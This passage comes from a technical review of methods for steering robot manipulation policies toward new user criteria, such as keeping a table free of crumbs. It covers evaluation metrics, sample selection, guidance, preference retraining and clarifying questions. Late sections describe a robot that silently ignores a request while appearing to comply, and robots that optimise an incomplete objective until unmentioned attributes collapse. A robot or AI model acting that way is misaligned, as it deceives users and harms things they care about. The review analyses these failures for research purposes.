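where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights the user sets, $\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the list of returns the policy then earns, and $f^d$ measures how well the two match on objective $d$. In practice, they use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if the relation is reversed.

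For example, suppose we ask a robot for five levels of speed, from slowest to fastest, and its actual speeds rank 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. With $n$ levels and differences $\delta_i$ between the requested and actual ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the measure on three video games. In Tetris, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87, so the weights worked as intended. In Snake, one objective had a correlation of 0.96, but another had −0.66, which means that raising its weight tended to reduce the reward. An average over the objectives would have hidden this.

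The usual measures of multi-objective policies don't reliably detect such problems. Hypervolume, for example, is the size of the region of outcomes that a policy's trade-offs match or beat, so higher is better. In Snake, it was 1.17 for a policy that users couldn't adjust because it had no preference input, and 1.02 for the policy that had one.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the change. A robot that takes 20.0 seconds when asked to be slow and 19.8 when asked to be fast can still score a perfect 1. The test should therefore also report the difference in results between the lowest and highest requests, as Cercola and colleagues did for the cubes.

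A policy can also serve some users well while neglecting others. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured this neglect as the share of weight settings for which a policy achieves less than 90% of a baseline's weighted score. They tested policies trained with hindsight relabeling, which treats the trade-off the robot happened to achieve as the one the user had asked for. Shianifar and colleagues' method also uses this idea. Relabeling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and simulated task, and better in only one. Blending the achieved weights with the original ones reduced the neglected share from 69% to 6%.

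### Finding criteria that people care about

Researchers who choose the held-out criteria themselves may pick ones that are easy to measure. People's written explanations for preferring one attempt to another would be a better source of criteria, and two large evaluations of robot policies collect them.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, had evaluators at seven universities compare seven policies on real robot arms. The evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. In each of the 612 comparisons, they gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the policy they preferred and explained why. The evaluators decided for themselves what counted as better.

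Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, collected more than 8,500 preferences online, using videos of six VLAs in simulated copies of real scenes. Here too, people had to explain their choices in writing, which the researchers found made the judgements more accurate.

If many explanations mention that an arm hesitated or knocked things over, those are criteria that people notice without prompting. The explanations could also help test a reward model, which should rank the chosen attempt higher when given the criterion from the explanation. However, people were choosing the better attempt overall, so someone who writes "it was gentler" may have preferred that attempt mainly because it succeeded. Annotators would still need to judge gentleness separately. The data also can't show whether these policies would have been gentler if asked, because nobody asked them.

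### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose the toast robot is hygienic in 25% of attempts by default and 50% when the user asks for hygiene. With $n$ attempts for each prompt, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{n}}.$$

With 20 attempts each, the margin of error is 29 percentage points, so the observed difference of 25 points could be due to chance. With 80 attempts each, the margin would be about 15 points, and a 25-point difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

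Robot experiments in this field often use about 20 attempts per result, as Torne and colleagues did. If the true rates were 25% and 50%, an experiment of that size would detect the difference only about 40% of the time, while one with 80 attempts per prompt would detect it about 90% of the time. A small experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the robot ignores the request.

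Running all five prompts 80 times takes 400 attempts per criterion. At one minute each, that is nearly seven hours of robot time, or about 67 hours for ten criteria, not including the time to score the videos. Simulation greatly reduces that time, but it only works for criteria that the simulator can represent, and few simulators model scattered crumbs.

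## How can a trained policy be made to meet a new criterion?

If adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't change how a robot behaves, engineers can still steer its trained policy, which means changing which actions it carries out without changing its weights, or retrain it briefly. The choice depends mainly on the policy's support, the range of behaviour it already produces with more than negligible probability. Steering may be enough for a toast-making robot that sometimes leaves a clean table, but a robot that never does must first learn how.

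### Choosing among predicted outcomes

Policies such as π0.5 start with random numbers and refine them over several steps into a short sequence of actions. Different starting numbers can lead to different movements in the same situation, so a simple way to steer the policy toward a new criterion is to generate several sequences and carry out the one that best meets it.

To find the best one before the arm moves, Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMSTEER*, combine a policy with a world model and a judge. They use a Franka arm and π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. The system repeats four steps:

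1. π0 generates five sequences of ten actions each. The system adds eight fixed movements: left, right, up, down, forwards, backwards, and opening or closing the gripper.
2. A world model predicts what the camera would show during each of the 13 sequences. It works with compressed descriptions of images, so a prediction takes 0.59 seconds. A model that generates video took 23 seconds on the same computer.
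3. A judge compares each predicted image with the next one and estimates how much closer the robot has come to completing the instruction. The sum of these estimates is the sequence's score.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

The researchers didn't train any of the three models on data from the test laboratory. They had the arm pick up four unfamiliar objects, including a whiteboard eraser and a roll of tape, and put each in a container, with 20 attempts per object.

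| Available sequences | How the system chose | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One from π0 | No choice | 23.75% |
| Five from π0 | Judge | 42.5% |
| Eight fixed movements | Judge | 0% |
| All 13 | At random | 0% |
| All 13 | Judge | 66.25% |

The first two rows suggest that π0 could already generate useful movements but often carried out a worse one. Adding the fixed movements gave the system more options. They are useless alone, but a small sideways step can help when the gripper is beside an object and none of π0's own sequences would move the gripper into position.

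Cui and colleagues used the judge only to assess progress on the task. In a second test, they counted how often the arm reached for the object named in the instruction, which rose from 38.75% to 56.25%. Neither test measured how the arm moved. To steer the arm away from dropping crumbs, they would need a judge that can assess crumbs and a world model whose predicted images show them. Looking ten actions ahead may also not be enough, since crumbs might fall only later.

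### Adding a sense of touch

Some differences in how a robot does a task, such as how firmly it grips, hardly show in a picture. In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) put a touch sensor on one of the robot's fingertips and trained a world model to predict both the sensor's readings and the camera images.

Their policy generates ten sequences. The reward model Robometer scores the predicted final image of each sequence against a goal, such as transferring liquid to the blue cup. The system then adjusts the first eight actions of the highest-scoring sequence for touch. It adds a little noise to these actions and has the policy refine them again in four steps. At each step, it shifts the actions in the direction that raises a second score, which measures how well the predicted touch readings match a phrase such as "grasp lightly".

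Steering raised success from 30% to 90% at wiping marks of a given colour off a whiteboard, from 30% to 75% at moving liquid with a dropper, and from 40% to 80% at inserting a peg into the correct hole. Each percentage is based on 20 attempts.

The dropper task comes closest to a criterion about how the robot does a task. The touch judge receives "grasp lightly" while the arm carries the dropper and "grasp heavily" when it should release the liquid. In one example, the touch scores followed the estimated grip force as it increased. But Wu and colleagues chose these phrases to help the robot complete the task, and they measured whether it spilled anything. They didn't test the case where a user wants a light grip for its own sake. In the other two tasks, the touch judge received only "wipe the board" and "insert the peg".

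In the wiping and peg tasks, 25 of the policy's 50 demonstrations showed each goal, so both goals were well within the range of behaviour it had learned. *RoboPrompt* (2026) relies on the same condition. Its policies were trained on data in which bread went into a pot, a left toaster or a right toaster. Without steering, the policies favoured some destinations over others, but users selected the one they wanted through occasional input at run time.

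A policy that succeeds more often by itself can be harder to steer. When Wu and colleagues added touch readings to their policy's input, its success rate at inserting the peg without steering rose from 40% to 60%. With steering, it reached only 70%, compared with 80% for the policy without touch. They suspect that the extra input narrowed the range of movements the policy generates. The difference after steering is only two of 20 attempts, and the dropper task showed a small difference in the opposite direction. The wiping task gives clearer evidence. Both policies succeeded 30% of the time without steering, and steering raised this to 70% for the policy with touch and 90% for the policy without it.

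### Guiding a movement while it takes shape

Choosing among finished sequences fails if none of them is good. Guidance instead changes a sequence while the policy is still refining it. For policies like π0.5, the adjustment is

$$\hat{v} = v + \lambda\,\nabla_a R(a).$$

Here $a$ is the unfinished sequence of actions, $v$ is the direction in which the policy would change it next, and $R$ is a score for the new criterion. The gradient $\nabla_a R(a)$ is the direction in which a small change to the actions raises the score fastest, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this gradient.

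Suppose the unfinished sequence would carry a cup 10 cm above the table and the user wants 15 cm. One possible score is $R = -(h-15)^2$, where $h$ is the height in centimetres. Its gradient is $-2(h-15)$, which is 10 at the current height. With $\lambda = 0.05$, guidance adds 0.5 to the policy's own upward change. At 14 cm the gradient is 2 and guidance adds 0.1, so the addition shrinks as the cup approaches the requested height.

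*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to write the score. Other models first mark relevant points on the objects and find their positions in space. The VLM then divides the task into stages and writes a short scoring program for each, using quantities such as distances between points. The system refines several action sequences at once. It pushes them apart at the start so that they don't all become the same movement, and later copies the ones with higher scores and drops the others.

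Guidance raised the success of a version of π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8% on simulated tasks in which the researchers had moved the objects or changed the instructions. On a real arm, it raised average success on familiar tasks by 19 percentage points, to 69%. When the researchers replaced a banana with a mug that the policy had never been trained on, the ordinary policy failed every time and the guided one succeeded 40% of the time. In simulation, success fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the gradient, even though the system still copied the better sequences.

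Liu and colleagues also measured only task success, and their programs describe where things should go. Similar programs could express some criteria about how the robot does the task. To keep the cup away from a laptop, a program only needs the distance between them, and it can get the arm's speed from the planned actions. As with the reward programs in ROSETTA, the criterion has to depend on something the system can measure or predict. A criterion about crumbs would need a formula that relates the toast's planned path to the mess it leaves.

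Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL2-VLA* that choosing among samples keeps the robot within its learned behaviour, whereas guidance can move it outside that behaviour. Guidance then depends on the accuracy of the model that directs it, and the resulting movement may be unlike any the policy was trained on. The same risk appears in *RoboIRS* (2026), which steers a policy by changing the numbers inside its network. On some of its tasks, moderate steering increased success, but stronger steering reduced it again.

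Steering can also spoil a good movement. Tan and colleagues sorted recorded situations by how far π0's actions were from the recorded ones. In the 1,024 worst cases, methods that added variety to the samples came closer to the correct action than rewording the instruction did, but in the 1,024 best cases they did worse than rewording. The researchers therefore turn steering on only when a detector predicts that the robot will fail. That trigger would not help with crumbs, because a robot can complete the task and still make a mess.

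### How often the right movement turns up

Choosing among samples works only if at least one sample meets the criterion. Suppose each sample does so with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ samples then miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one meets it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

The judge also has to recognise a good sample when there is one. For example, a judge might approve 90% of the samples that meet the criterion and 10% of those that don't. The robot then carries out one of the approved samples at random, or any sample if the judge approves none.

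| Share of samples that meet the criterion | Chance that 16 samples include one | Chance that the robot carries one out with this judge | Samples needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 69% | 14 |
| 0.02 | 28% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2,995 |

The system of Cui and colleagues takes about one second per sample. At that rate, the numbers in the last column correspond to 14 seconds, two and a half minutes and 50 minutes per decision. Running the samples in parallel would reduce the time, but generating more samples wouldn't correct the judge's errors. When few of the samples are good, most approvals are mistakes, as in the earlier example of a judge of tidiness. For $p = 0.02$, only about 16% of the approved samples meet the criterion, however many the policy generates.

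Real judges are hardly better than the imaginary one. The visual judge of Wu and colleagues put 85% of pairs of predicted outcomes in the order people preferred. But to find one good sample among 16, a judge has to rank it above all 15 others. If the scores of good and bad samples follow bell curves of equal width, a judge with 85% accuracy on pairs picks the good one only about 41% of the time.

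The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, but Tan and colleagues observe that samples from one policy tend to be similar movements that fail in similar ways. In an extreme case, all samples meet the criterion in a fifth of situations and none do in the rest. The average share is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one of 16 samples meets the criterion is 20%, compared with 97% if the samples were independent.

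Most attempts involve many decisions. If the arm has to avoid spilling crumbs at each of 20 decisions, and the chance that the samples include a suitable action is 97% each time, the chance that they do all 20 times is about 54%. Even a perfect judge can't raise that figure. A criterion that depends on one decision, such as picking up the spatula, is easier to meet by sampling than one that applies throughout the attempt.

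The simplest way to estimate how often a policy already meets the new criterion is to run it unsteered and have people judge the results. But finding no clean table in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of 5%, and ruling out a rate of 2% takes about 150 attempts without a clean table. A robot also needs something to do when no sample is acceptable. The systems described here carry out the highest-scoring sample anyway, and the next section discusses robots that stop and ask.

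### Moving the support by retraining

When a policy almost never produces the wanted behaviour, retraining can make that behaviour more common. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this in small stages. It aims for behaviour outside the policy's "effective support", which it defines as the trajectories whose probability density is above a small threshold.

Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, usually 30 to 50.
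2. The user selects the preferred ones. In simulation, a program ranked the successful attempts by a measured quantity, such as height, and kept the top 40%.
3. The researchers retrain the policy with two kinds of prompt. The preferred attempts have a special marker before the instruction. Successful attempts from all rounds so far appear with the ordinary instruction.
4. The policy then runs with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the marker makes. Its attempts become the next batch.

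π0.7 uses the same technique with its metadata, but Rho and colleagues apply it more strongly. They multiply the difference between the policy's output with and without the marker by $w = 5$ and add the result to the output without it. π0.7's settings correspond to a $w$ of only 2.3 to 3.2. If the marker alone would raise the planned height from 10 to 11 cm, guidance aims for 15.

In theory, guidance changes the probability of each trajectory $\tau$ from $p(\tau)$ to something proportional to

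$$p(\tau)\,g(\tau)^w,$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the chance that the user selects that trajectory. Suppose 5% of attempts lift the object high. The user selects 90% of these and 37% of the rest, which comes to about 40% of all attempts. Imitating the selected attempts, which corresponds to $w = 1$, makes high lifts 11% of the total. With $w = 5$ they become 82%. The researchers prove that increasing $w$ can't make the average result worse by the user's own standard, under these idealised assumptions.

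This theory explains how rare behaviour becomes common, but it can't account for new behaviour, because if $p(\tau)$ is zero, multiplying it by any number still gives zero. For new behaviour, the method relies on the network to generalise. A policy trained to lift to 11 cm with the marker and 10 cm without it may produce a workable lift at 15 cm when guidance pushes it there. If it does, the user can select that lift in the next round.

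In the real-robot experiments, an arm had to place a cube on a plate. π0.5 couldn't do this at first, so the researchers trained it on 100 demonstrations before asking for changes in how it did the task.

| Preference | Before | After | Labelled attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube higher | 10.7 cm | 19.8 cm | 150 |
| Finish faster | 19.8 s | 10.8 s | 150 |

Three more rounds on height brought it only to 20.4 cm. In a third experiment, the researchers preferred attempts that threw the cube further, and the distance grew about 4.5 times. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds.

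The method reduced task success more in simulation. On LIBERO tasks, speed improved by 25% to 38% within ten rounds, and one task's maximum lifting height rose by 65% within eight, but task success fell by 20% to 30% under the most aggressive steering. In most experiments, success stayed above 90% during the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change, so a user could stop there.

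The starting policy limits how much PrefPI can change a robot's behavior. In one simulated task, Rho and colleagues asked for a larger detour on the way to an object, and the success rate dropped to about 30%. Over 250 attempts, the original policy's detours had averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of only 0.022 cm, so the preferred attempts were almost identical to the others. A competing method, which learns a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, produced a larger detour and succeeded more often on this task, but it did worse than PrefPI on the other two tasks in the comparison.

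A controlled experiment supports the explanation that more varied demonstrations make it easier to steer a policy to heights they don't include. The researchers trained two policies on 100 artificial demonstrations each. Lifting height averaged 15 cm in both sets, but ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and from 14 to 16 cm in the other, so neither included a 24 cm lift. After steering, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm with more than 85% success, while the other reached about 20 cm with roughly 50%.

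A robot can improve gradually in height, speed and throwing distance, because a slightly higher lift is already slightly better. But for the toast robot's hygiene, there is no useful halfway point between gripping bread with bare fingers and using a spatula. If every attempt used the fingers, selecting the best ones would not teach the robot to use the spatula. The same problem arises if every attempt leaves the table equally messy. In such cases the robot probably needs demonstrations of the missing behaviour.

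### What each new criterion costs

The experiments used different robots and tasks, so comparisons of the resources they needed are rough. The last row is the earlier estimate for adding a sixth axis to the toast policy.

| Method | New labels | Work before use | Delay at run time | Existing axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing samples (Cui and colleagues) | None, if the judge is already accurate | None | About 13 s per steering step | Policy's weights unchanged |
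| Vision and touch (Wu and colleagues) | None, if both judges are already accurate | World model trained on about 250 extra attempts per task | 0.47 s per eight actions | Policy's weights unchanged |
| Guidance by a program (Liu and colleagues) | None | A VLM writes the score | Grows with the number of sequences | Policy's weights unchanged |
| Repeated retraining (Rho and colleagues) | 150 attempts | 9,000 to 15,000 training steps | Second calculation for the marker | Not tested |
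| Sixth axis for the toast policy | Comparisons, unless the judge is already accurate | Up to 30,000 training steps | None | Need checking again |

Even where the entry under labels is "none", a judge still needs to be checked on the new criterion, which could take a few dozen comparisons. The entry also leaves out earlier work, such as training a world model. Cui and colleagues trained theirs on 384 data-centre graphics processors for two to three days, though they can reuse it for other tasks and criteria.

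Three rounds of PrefPI process 108,000 examples, about a ninth of the 960,000 processed in the toast project's fine-tuning. The difference in training steps is smaller because each PrefPI step uses 12 examples rather than 32. Each round can run on one graphics processor.

Steering adds time to every attempt, while retraining takes most of its time at the beginning. If an attempt has 20 steering steps at 13 seconds each, steering adds more than four minutes. After a dozen such attempts, the added time exceeds the 50 minutes or so that a robot needs to make 150 attempts of 20 seconds each for retraining. At 0.47 seconds per step, it would take over 300 attempts to add the same delay. Slow steering therefore suits an occasional request better than a permanent preference, although these figures leave out the time for labelling, resetting the scene and training.

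Retraining a policy to meet a new criterion needs fewer new labels when other tasks already have labels for that criterion. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a model that learns to recognise preferences in labelled tasks, then labels demonstrations of a new task with 96.4% accuracy. Training on these labels raised preference following on a real robot from 52.5% to 92.5%, with similar task success. The method doesn't add new criteria, though, because users still choose from the preferences in the original labelled tasks.

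The effect on existing criteria is the least studied drawback. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a user can switch it off and restore the robot's original behavior. While it is on, however, a judge that scores samples only on crumbs may always choose the slowest one, even if the user has also asked for speed. To prevent this, the judge would also have to score the old criteria, and fewer samples would satisfy them all.

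Retraining can permanently damage the old behaviour, as Li and colleagues found when they trained a robot on ordinary tasks and then on preferences. Rho and colleagues don't test whether a policy keeps one preference after learning another, and their method has only one marker. Someone who wants a robot to lift higher now and work faster later would presumably need a second marker and some of the old examples in the new training data. Removing the marker might not restore the original behaviour, because the unmarked training data also includes successful attempts by the later, altered policies.

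## What should a robot do about a criterion it cannot serve, or one nobody mentioned?

Retraining takes hours, so a robot will sometimes receive a request that it can't meet yet. Suppose a user asks for toast without crumbs on the table, but the policy has no axis for crumbs and never leaves the table clean. The robot still has to do something, and each option has a different cost for the user:

| Response | What the robot does | Cost to the user |
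|---|---|---|
| Ignore the criterion | Plates the toast as usual | A false belief that the robot took the request into account |
| Approximate it | Moves more smoothly, in the hope of dropping fewer crumbs | Slower toast, and perhaps just as many crumbs |
| Decline | Says that it can't keep the table clean | The user has to wipe the table or make the toast |
| Ask | Checks what the user means | An interruption, which is wasted if the answer doesn't help |
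| Learn | Requests labels or demonstrations | Time and effort before anything improves |

A robot that silently ignores a request can appear to comply. If 30% of its ordinary attempts leave the table clean, a user who asks for a clean table on three mornings has a 66% chance of seeing at least one and thinking the robot did as asked. This mistake matters more when the user relies on it. For example, a user might ask the robot to keep crumbs away from the plate of a guest who can't eat gluten. A user who believes the robot will do this may leave the plate where it is, but would move it if the robot declined.

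Approximation can also go wrong when it rewards a means to the user's goal. A designer might reward the robot for holding the toast over the tray, because this helps keep crumbs off the table. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the best policy stay at that goal and never go on to the final one. The robot might likewise hold the toast over the tray indefinitely.

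*CATWAY* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to choose between executing an instruction, asking a question and refusing. The robot's operator sets the costs:

| | Clear, feasible and permitted | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe or not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the only doubt is whether the robot can do what the user wants, and $p$ is the probability that it can't. The average penalty is $3p$ for executing, 1 for asking, and $4(1-p)$ for refusing. The robot should execute if $p$ is below 1/3, refuse if it is above 3/4, and ask in between.

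These penalties apply to the instruction as a whole. A robot that can plate the toast but can't avoid crumbs might do best to make the toast and warn the user, but the table doesn't include that option.

Some benchmarks test whether robots abstain when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tells the robot to abstain if a request depends on a private preference it can't know, contains contradictory requirements or needs a capability it lacks. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) applies a similar rule to questions about a scene, such as whether something looks comfortable. The crumbs request differs from one that depends on a private preference, because the user has already said what they want. The robot has to recognise that it can't measure or produce that result.

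### Noticing that a criterion is missing

People's behaviour can reveal a gap in the robot's list of criteria. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) consider a robot arm with a short list of features, such as distance from a laptop. The robot assumes that a person who guides the arm is trying to keep a weighted sum of these features low. If no weights make the person's behaviour look sensible, the list is probably missing something.

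For a demonstrated path $\mathbf{x}$ with features $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$, the model is

$$P(\mathbf{x} \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\mathbf{x})}}{\sum_{\bar{\mathbf{x}}} e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\bar{\mathbf{x}})}}.$$

The weights $\theta$ determine the cost of each path, and the sum covers the alternatives $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. $\beta$ describes how closely people's choices follow the cost. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at high values they nearly always take the path with the lowest cost. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and use it as a measure of confidence. They keep the overall size of $\theta$ fixed because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged.

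Suppose three paths have costs of 0, 1 and 2 under some weights. If the person takes the lowest-cost path, the probability of that choice is 0.95 at $\beta = 3$ and 0.33 at $\beta = 0$, so that choice is evidence for high confidence. If they take the highest-cost path, the probability is 0.002 at $\beta = 3$ and 0.33 at $\beta = 0$, so that choice is evidence for low confidence. When the most likely $\beta$ is low for every setting of the weights, the robot can flag this.

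To test this, 12 people guided a real arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not one of the robot's features, confidence was low for all weights.

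The method failed when a missing feature overlapped with a known one. When the body-avoiding task began from a different position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence was low when demonstrations avoided the body but not the laptop, so more varied input can expose the error.

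The robot also raised a false alarm. It expected someone who wanted the cup close to the table to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration of this known criterion therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together indicated the right weights.

For a push during the task, the robot needs a faster estimate. Bobu and colleagues compare the push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

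$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

$k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. Suppose the robot's only criterion is height, and someone pushes the arm down with 3 units of force and sideways with 4. The squared force is 25, but 9 would have been enough for the change in height, so the excess is 16. With $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the confidence is $2/(2 \times 16)$, or about 0.06. With only half a unit of sideways force, the confidence would be 4.

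The robot then updates its weights only to the extent that it can explain the push. In a study with 12 participants, when the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's list, this method brought the arm's behaviour significantly closer to the target than a fixed $\beta$ did. The two methods did not differ significantly when the feature was on the list. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but did not give it significantly higher ratings for how well the robot understood them or did the task as they wanted.

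These ratings make sense because the robot protected its old objective by largely disregarding the push. The participant's request was still unmet. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could instead stop and ask, and the person could then teach it the missing feature by guiding its arm, as described earlier.

The method needs a physical action and an explicit cost function that can explain it, so it can't be applied directly to a typed request for a VLA. A longer list of features also makes it easier to find weights that fit any single push, so the robot may mistake a missing criterion for noise until it has received much more input.

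### Acting, asking or getting help

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a similar check to policies that a judge steers by choosing among predicted outcomes. The system samples ten movements, and a VLM describes the predicted outcome of each in words. A second VLM, the judge, then either picks the description that best fits the request or answers "none of the above".

VLMs are often overconfident in such choices. The researchers correct for this with conformal prediction, which replaces the single best answer with a set of plausible ones:

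1. They prepare 80 practice runs with different instructions and starting scenes, and label all the correct answers at each stage.
2. For each run, they find the lowest probability that the judge gave to any correct answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the judge nearly overlooked a correct answer.
3. They want the set to contain every correct answer at least 85% of the time. With 80 runs, the cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the 69th-lowest score, because 0.85 × 81 rounds up to 69.
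4. For a new request, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

Suppose $\hat{q}$ is 0.8, so an answer enters the set if its probability is at least 0.2. If the judge gives 0.55 to the left bin, 0.35 to the right bin and 0.10 to "none", both bins enter and the robot asks which one the user means. If only the left bin enters, the robot acts. If only "none" enters, a person takes over the controls, and the researchers train a small network on the corrections. This network adjusts the original policy's movements without changing its weights. The system applies the adjustment to only half of the samples, to keep the old behaviour.

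The researchers also have the VLM list the user's possible intentions before it judges the answers. In one example, the user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten samples use the right-hand hole. The VLM strongly favours that hole when asked directly, but if it first considers a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none" gets about 0.10. That still wouldn't be enough to make the robot ask, given the cut-off above.

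On a real arm that put a cup in one of two bins, success rose at each stage. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| System | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% |
| Uncalibrated judge | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated judge that can ask questions | 85% | 65% |
| The same, after training on corrections | 90% | 80% |

When instructions were ambiguous, the system with the uncalibrated judge took a wrong action in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the calibrated one. The calibrated system correctly asked for help in 25% of trials. After training, it no longer did so, and its wrong actions rose to 20%, though this was an increase of only two trials.

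People had to control the arm for about 6% of each attempt on the cup task, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. Yuan and colleagues count a clarifying question as a single time step of control, so the comparison assumes that answering one takes people very little effort.

They prove that the set contains all the correct answers with a probability of at least 85%, provided that new requests come from the same distribution as the practice runs and the descriptions match what would really happen. The 85% is an average across requests, so it doesn't apply to each one separately. Training changes the policy's movements, so the researchers have to recalibrate the judge afterwards.

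A new criterion almost certainly violates the first condition. In the cup experiment, the test instructions came from the same list as the practice instructions. In all the experiments, the ambiguity was about which bin or hole to use or which way a handle should face, never about how carefully or quickly the robot should work.

The descriptions could also hide the gap. If all ten say that the robot puts the toast on the plate, the system merges them into one answer, and the judge might choose it confidently even though no description mentions crumbs. The system could catch this only if the descriptions covered the state of the table and the judge had another option, such as "can't tell".

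### When a robot optimises only what people mention

Users leave out most of what they care about. Someone who asks for fast toast is unlikely to mention crumbs, the butter dish or the cat. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a robot optimises an incomplete list of what the user cares about.

In one model, a person's utility depends on $L$ attributes and rises with each of them, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's objective covers only $J < L$ of these attributes, and the robot improves that objective as far as the resources allow.

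Suppose a robot divides 9 units of effort among speed, hygiene and a clean table, and the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives a total value of $3\sqrt{3} \approx 5.20$. If the user mentions only speed and hygiene, the robot spends 4.5 units on each and nothing on the table, and the total falls to $2\sqrt{4.5} \approx 4.24$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this result. If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot could raise its own objective by moving any effort left there to the mentioned ones.

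Even so, the result isn't always worse than the starting point. A robot that began by spending all 9 units on the table would have a value of 3, so optimising speed and hygiene would raise it.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete list eventually takes utility below any level we choose, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

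Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms shows the effect of the second condition. An even split is worth 3.30. If the robot must spend at least 0.01 units of effort on the table, optimising the other two attributes gives −1.60. If the minimum is only 0.0001 units, the result is −6.20. In a real kitchen, there is a limit to how dirty a slice of toast can make the table, but a robot that neglects fire safety can do far more damage.

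Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. A robot could keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on its objective would be a real gain. But it would need to know what to keep constant. Alternatively, the person could update the objective as the robot works, but a robot that wastes resources could do great damage before the next update. The researchers therefore assume that the robot lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this helps a mentioned one, and that it doesn't change the world too quickly between updates.

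Combining the remedies works best in theory. At each step, the person names the attribute where extra effort would help most and the one where it would help least. The robot trades effort between these two and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example with square roots, the robot starts with 4.5 units on speed, 4.5 on hygiene and none on the table. Splitting the speed units evenly between speed and the table gives 2.25, 4.5 and 2.25, for a total value of 5.12. Evening out speed and hygiene then raises the value to 5.17, and further steps approach the maximum of 5.20. The researchers prove that this process reaches the best outcome if returns diminish and trade-offs become steeper in the usual way.

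This remedy works only if people can add criteria to the robot's objective. The toast policy has no input for the state of the table, so its user couldn't take even the first step.

### Why imitation limits the damage, and when it doesn't

The theorems assume a robot that maximizes its objective. A reward-conditioned policy instead imitates attempts that earned the requested scores. Asking it for more speed should therefore change its performance on an unmentioned criterion only to the extent that speed and that criterion were related in the data.

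Suppose speed and the amount of crumbs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{crumbs} \mid \text{speed} = x] = 0.6\,x.$$

Asking for a speed two standard deviations above average raises the expected amount of crumbs by 1.2 standard deviations. Individual attempts vary around this with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$, so about 93% of them leave more crumbs than the average attempt, and about 7% leave fewer.

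This protection weakens if the user asks for more speed than any stored attempt achieved, because the correlation may no longer hold there.

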